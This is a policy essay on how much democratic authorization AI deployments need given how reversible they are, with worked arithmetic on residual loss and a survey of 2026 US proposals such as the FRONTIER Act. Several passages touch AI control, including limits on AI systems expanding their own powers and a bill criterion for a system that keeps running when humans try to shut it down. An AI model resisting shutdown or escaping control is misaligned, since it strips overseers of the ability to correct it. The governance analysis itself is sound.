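1. A decision needs special authorization because no one can undo it.
2. People can undo much of what happens when a company deploys an AI model.
3. Deploying an AI model therefore needs less authorization.

The argument is attractive because its premise is that irreversible decisions need more than an ordinary mandate, yet its conclusion is permissive. There is good evidence for the second step, since both OpenAI and the US State Department have replaced a model within days.

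The conclusion still does not follow, because the first step is about what people cannot undo and the second is about how much they can. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney can stitch up the wound, refund the fee and apologise, but the patient is complaining about the loss of the kidney. The argument also does not apply to people who, like Samuel, want a public decision for reasons other than irreversibility.

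A more careful version of the argument holds that a decision needs less authorization as the prospects of reversing it improve. That is right in principle, but the share of the consequences that people can undo is a poor measure of those prospects.

### The loss that remains

In the two-period example, a government could deploy a technology at once or wait one period to learn whether it was harmful. Suppose a harmful technology still in use in the second period causes a loss of H, instead of 70, and the government has a chance r of withdrawing it in time. Deploying now is worth 18 − 0.2 × H × (1 − r). Waiting is still worth 8, so deploying now is better only if r is greater than 1 − 50/H.

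| Loss from a harmful technology (H) | Chance of withdrawal above which deploying now is better |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 70 | 29% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

In other words, H × (1 − r), the expected loss from a harmful technology after the government has tried to withdraw it, must be less than 50. A technology that could cause a loss of 40 passes this test even if no one could ever withdraw it. One that could cause a loss of 10,000 fails even if the government could withdraw it 99 times in 100, because the expected loss would still be 100.

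The formula gives the same result for a 99 per cent chance of undoing all of the harm and a certainty of undoing 99 per cent of it. That is reasonable for most harms. But if the harm is human extinction, the first case carries a small chance that everyone dies, while the second leaves most people alive to rebuild. Anyone who thinks extinction differs in kind from other losses should set a stricter requirement than the formula's.

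High reliability is also hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that withdrawal works at least 95 per cent of the time, a government would need to see 59 successful withdrawals in a row under realistic conditions. To be equally confident that it works at least 99.5 per cent of the time, it would need to see about 600. No one has withdrawn that many advanced AI models. When the possible loss is very large, a developer's assurance that it can recall a model therefore counts for little, even if it is sincere.

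The residual loss, meaning what remains after partial reversal, matters to authorization as well as to the decision to deploy. The most plausible version of the complaint from people who lose the vote is that some irreversible consequences are too large for any later victory to make up for. If a decision is partly reversible, a later victory has to make up only for the residual loss. A bare majority is enough when that loss is small, because the losers can hope to do better on the next question. If it is very large, they have the same complaint as if nothing were reversible.

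### Many small steps

Developers usually deploy AI in many steps, each of which may look easy to reverse. Suppose a society takes 20 steps and has a 97 per cent chance of being able to undo each one, independently of the others. The chance that it could undo all of them is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. Voters who approved each step because it was almost certainly reversible would have approved a programme with about a 46 per cent chance of leaving something permanent. For a 95 per cent chance of being able to undo the whole programme, each step would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent.

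The steps may not be independent. If one remedy works for all of them or for none, the chance of undoing them all rises to 97 per cent. This is roughly the case when all the systems run in a few data centres that the government can switch off. But the society then has a 3 per cent chance of being unable to undo anything, which would almost never happen with independent steps. If all the repairs need the same few engineers, fixing one system leaves another broken, and the chance of undoing everything can fall as low as 40 per cent.

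Later steps can also make earlier ones harder to undo. An office may automate its letters, then its records, then its decisions, and finally dismiss the clerks who knew how to do all three. If the chance of undoing a step falls by one percentage point each time, from 97 per cent for the first to 78 per cent for the last, the chance of undoing all 20 is only about 7 per cent, compared with 0.54 if every step stayed at 97 per cent. Practice has the opposite effect, since a team that has withdrawn ten systems will probably be better at withdrawing the eleventh. But offices seldom practise undoing automation, so 0.54 is probably too optimistic for AI that people build into their work.

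Shu and Wei (2026) apply the same reasoning to the actions of AI systems in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. If each action has a small, independent chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss grows with the number of actions. For example, a system that takes a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent loss, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The result depends on the average risk staying above some minimum. If engineers halved the risk per action whenever the number of actions doubled, the chance of at least one loss would hardly change.

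They propose that only humans be allowed to authorize decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing code that spreads by itself. AI systems would also have no direct control over critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and could expand their own powers only with outside approval. These limits are sensible, but if many low-risk actions can add up to an irreversible loss, as their own arithmetic suggests, requiring authorization only for high-risk actions will not prevent it.

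A rule that required special authorization only for single irreversible decisions would not cover a long series of reversible ones that together could be hard to reverse. A better rule would require the developer or ministry to describe the whole programme at the start and seek approval for all of it. Planning authorities in many countries already assess connected building projects together, so that a developer cannot avoid scrutiny by dividing a large estate into small applications.

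### Who can order the reversal

If only the developer can order a reversal, the people who lost a vote do not get their second chance. They could win every election for twenty years and still have to ask the company to order it. The villagers of Kisarawe were in a similar position, since others had the means to restore their swamp.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that if a superintelligent system has a role in government, identifiable human institutions must have the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and must be able to use that authority without needing abilities they lack. Rost also borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is dominated by anyone with an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Both ideas apply to ordinary companies too. A developer that has always withdrawn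 faulty models promptly may deserve trust, but the public still depends on its goodwill.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give some of this power to a public official. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the bill, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company that violated such an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

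If the secretary had this power, the losing side could gain control of reversal by winning the presidency, because the president appoints the secretary. That would be a large improvement on having to ask the company. But it would not help against a president who was using AI to stay in office illegally, because that president would also control the secretary. For AI that the government itself controls, the power to order a reversal should belong to someone else, such as a court or the legislature.

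An official also needs staff who can tell when to use the power. According to a LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would have one new office license the private auditors, review incident reports, decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, and advise the secretary on emergency orders. If that office had to rely on the developer to explain what a model could do, the government would have legal control over the reversal but could not independently judge when to use it.

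A government can also have the authority but lack the technical means. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. This would meet Rost's requirement better than a legal power alone, though neither could shut down copies of a model whose weights the company had already published.

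### How long the chance lasts

If people can reverse a decision for only a year, that option protects only those who learn of the harm and can act on it within the year. A fourteen-year-old won't be old enough to vote by then, and nobody could respond in time to an illness that takes ten years to appear.

The timing of elections makes the problem worse. Suppose a country votes every four years, and a government deploys an AI system at a random point in that cycle. If reversal remains possible for one year, there is a one in four chance that an election falls within that year. If a new parliament then needs a year to pass a law, one year is never long enough. To guarantee the outvoted side a second chance, reversal must remain possible for five years, the four-year term plus the year of lawmaking. Governments can act faster in an emergency, but then the outvoted side depends on the people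 who outvoted it to reverse the decision.

On some estimates, open models match the best closed ones in about four months, and Congress has not legislated faster than that. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July 2026. More than four months later, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so a closed model's abilities could have spread irreversibly to open models while the bill was waiting. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce the bill.

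A reversal, once ordered, must also last. PolicyRisk reports that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could lapse after about 45 days, and that a final one would generally last up to 90 days, though the secretary could renew it. Short orders protect well against a secretary who abuses the power, but they also let a company wait and then resume deployment, while the government has to keep proving its case.

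Laws that prevent others from acting can shorten the useful period further. The FRONTIER Act also limits certain state AI laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress could lift the limit at any time, but a state that discovered a new harm in the first year might be unable to act before the harm became practically irreversible.

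An expiry date on the original permission solves part of the problem. If permission to use an AI system ends after three years unless parliament renews it, those who lost the first vote get a second one on a known date and need only block renewal. The second vote offers a real choice only if the ministry can still work without the system by then, so the permission should also require the ministry to keep enough trained staff to do so.

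### Where ordinary law is enough

Some deployments pass all of these tests. For example, a town council might use a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection. It keeps two people on the telephone line and switches the chatbot off for one day a month to check that they can cope. Both this council and the next can cancel the contract at a month's notice. Even if the chatbot is useless, the residual loss is a few missed collections. An ordinary vote is enough to authorize this.

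The developer's argument is correct for cases like this one, in which the reversal has been tested, costs little, can be ordered by a public body, and will remain possible for long enough. Requiring more approval in such cases would be a mistake. If every chatbot needed a referendum, voters would soon stop reading the questions. A small group could delay a useful service to extract concessions, and large companies could afford the procedure more easily than small ones. Developers would also have no reason to pay for reversibility if a reversible deployment needed as much approval as an irreversible one.

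Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, with about 561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of how much the state laws would cost, but it is reasonable to think they would cost something.

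A deployment that fails one of the tests may still not need special authorization, because some failures have simpler remedies. If only the company can order a reversal, an ordinary law can give a public body that power. If the time available for reversal is too short, an expiry date and trained staff can extend it. If many small steps add up, parliament can vote on the whole programme. A large residual loss has no such remedy, so partial reversibility weakens the case for special authorization least in that situation. The other failures matter mainly because they can make the residual loss larger than necessary.

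### A threshold or a sliding scale

A legislature that accepts this still has to choose a rule, such as a threshold or a sliding scale. Under a threshold rule, a deployment would need special authorization if its residual loss could exceed a fixed amount, and ordinary law would govern other deployments. Under a sliding scale, the requirement would rise with the residual loss, starting with public notice, then a licence, then a dedicated statute, and finally a qualified majority or a treaty.

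Condorcet's reasoning about majorities gives some support to a sliding scale. In the earlier example, each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of judging a project correctly, and good and bad projects are equally common. The best majority to require depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

| How many times worse it is to approve a bad project | Best majority out of 101 |
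|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 100 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 68 |

A two-thirds rule is therefore best only when approving a bad project is about a thousand times worse, although it begins to outperform a bare majority at about five times. The best majority also rises slowly, so a tenfold error in estimating the harm changes it by only about six votes. That partly answers the objection that no one can measure residual loss well enough to use it. These numbers depend on how likely voters are to be right. If each had a 60 per cent chance, 60 votes would be enough even in the last row.

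No parliament could set a separate majority for every AI model, and disputes about the right number would be hard to settle. A threshold is easier to apply because a company can find out in advance whether it needs approval. But the need for approval then depends only on which side of the threshold a project falls. A developer just above it would split its plans into smaller parts or submit a more optimistic estimate, and a developer far above it would gain nothing by making its system somewhat easier to reverse.

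The FRONTIER Act uses both approaches, though neither measures reversibility. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check, but better algorithms allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing, and the bill would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, describes requirements for developers above the threshold that depend on their size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that auditors would check only whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, but would also judge whether a very large developer's framework was good enough.

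A developer's size is a reasonable guide to how capable its models are likely to be, but a poor guide to whether a release can be undone. If audits were stricter for larger developers, a very large company that sells access to a model would face the strictest audit, even though it can withdraw access within hours. A smaller company that published the weights of an equally capable model would face a lighter audit.

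A three-step scale would probably work best. Ordinary law would apply to deployments with a small residual loss. A dedicated statute with an expiry date, like the French laws on nuclear waste, would apply where the residual loss could be serious but later governments could still contain it. A qualified majority or an international agreement would be required only where the residual loss could threaten a country's survival or its ability to govern itself. An independent body should assign each project to a step, and a developer should be able to move its project down a step by demonstrating a reversal, which would give it a reason to develop ways to reverse the project.

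### Five decisions compared

The ratings in the following table are this reference's own estimates of how hard it would be to undo the harm if each decision went badly wrong after several years of wide use.

| Decision | Ecological | Technological lock-in | Informational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to a model as a service | Low: the company can switch it off, and its emissions are small | Medium: users can change suppliers, but newcomers may never learn to work without AI | Medium: users keep the answers, and competitors can train on them | Low: several companies compete, and a government can order a withdrawal |
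| Publishing the weights of the most capable model | Medium: someone could use a copy to help make a pathogen | Low: users can run another model, and no supplier can trap them | High: no one can recall the copies | Medium: publication spreads power, but no later government can enforce a ban |
| Using AI to run public administration | Low: most office work does little physical damage | High: officials lose the skill to decide cases themselves | Medium: the state can keep the model to itself but cannot take back leaked records | Medium: fewer officials remain who could refuse an unlawful order, but voters can still replace the government |
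| Automating AI research | High: it could produce a system that no one can control | Medium: a developer that stops alone falls behind, but all could stop together | High: no one can withdraw a method that has spread | High: one developer's lead could grow until no government could restrain it |
| Using AI in military command | High: one wrong order could start a nuclear war | High: an army that goes back to human speed may lose to one that does not | Low: armies have strong reasons to keep their systems secret | High: a ruler no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on citizens |

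The rows cannot be ranked by counting their high ratings, because a nuclear war would outweigh everything else in the table. The ratings also differ in how much evidence supports them. Companies have withdrawn paid services and failed to recall published weights, so the ratings in those rows are fairly well supported. The ratings for automated research are the least certain, because they depend on how fast AI systems could improve each other and whether people would keep control.

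Ordinary law is normally enough for a paid AI service if a public body can order its withdrawal. Using AI in public administration needs a statute with an expiry date, because the main danger is that officials will gradually become unable to take the work back. That danger would be much greater if many ministries adopted AI at once, so parliament should consider their plans together. For open weights, only the first release at each level of ability needs approval beyond ordinary law, because later releases at that level change little.

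The case for special authorization is strongest for military command and for AI research that runs without human direction. In both, the worst outcome is so bad that even a high chance of reversal would leave an unacceptable expected loss. An army can also rarely test reversal properly, because reversal matters most in a war. Opponents can reply that a country that waits for a two-thirds vote may lose to an enemy that does not. This is a serious objection to national rules, and the best answer is an international agreement, which would be much harder to reach. The objection is weaker against requiring a human decision before any use of nuclear weapons, since a country can keep that rule whatever its enemies do.

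### What American law requires now

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but requires nothing like this. California's frontier AI law of 2025 makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act contains much the same duties and adds independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These duties help officials and the public learn what a company is doing, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

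State rules have also proved easy to change. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the public. A privacy group complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. As Andrae would expect, the legislature could easily revise its decision about AI, but the revision did not make the AI systems any easier to withdraw.

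California's law and the FRONTIER Act both define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The risk must be that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Deaths are irreversible, so the definition covers some of the right cases. But it treats a billion dollars of damage the same whether insurers could pay to repair it within a year or no one could repair it at all. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up in small steps, such as the loss of officials' skills.

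The FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of each. This is close to the economists' view that irreversibility is a disadvantage to weigh against benefits, except that the bill's definition does not mention the value of waiting. The bill also counts both releasing a model's weights and adding a new feature as examples of a "substantial modification". Either could require a new risk assessment, although a developer can remove a feature but cannot recall released weights.

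The bill does better at detecting trouble early. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, including unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model. But the essay says the government could "still only act on large events", because an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might therefore watch a small problem grow until it was too late to reverse it.

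President Trump's administration has preferred voluntary measures. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that an executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The timing is right, because only a review before release can prevent an irreversible step, but developers can decline to take part.

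On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

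The accord's main promise, repeated at several levels, is that companies will remedy any problems they find. This is a good rule for fixable faults, but it doesn't address faults that no one can fix or require companies to identify them before release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as acknowledging that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. That would make the promises enforceable, but each company would still authorize its own releases.

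Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials five days later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the force has 120 days to write a report on the dangers and benefits of AI, and that it will also coordinate federal policy. In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and require developers to disclose and audit the use of AI to build new AI. The audits would cover one of the two decisions with the strongest case for special authorization, but auditing a decision does not require anyone to approve it.

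Of the proposals so far, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to a rule about irreversibility. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. As Crowell & Moring explain, one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is that a system can keep operating when a human tries to shut it down, which means people could not reverse its deployment. This criterion is hard to apply because a system that shuts down in a test might not do so later. The bill also combines it with criteria that concern only ability.

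None of these proposals was law by early December 2026, and the American Constitution makes them hard to pass because overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of both houses. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes to override one. A company can publish the weights of its best model without asking Congress. Under the democratic argument about irreversible decisions, a bare majority could restrict a technology, but permitting it would take a larger one. With a president who opposes restrictions, American procedure instead requires the larger majority to restrict it.
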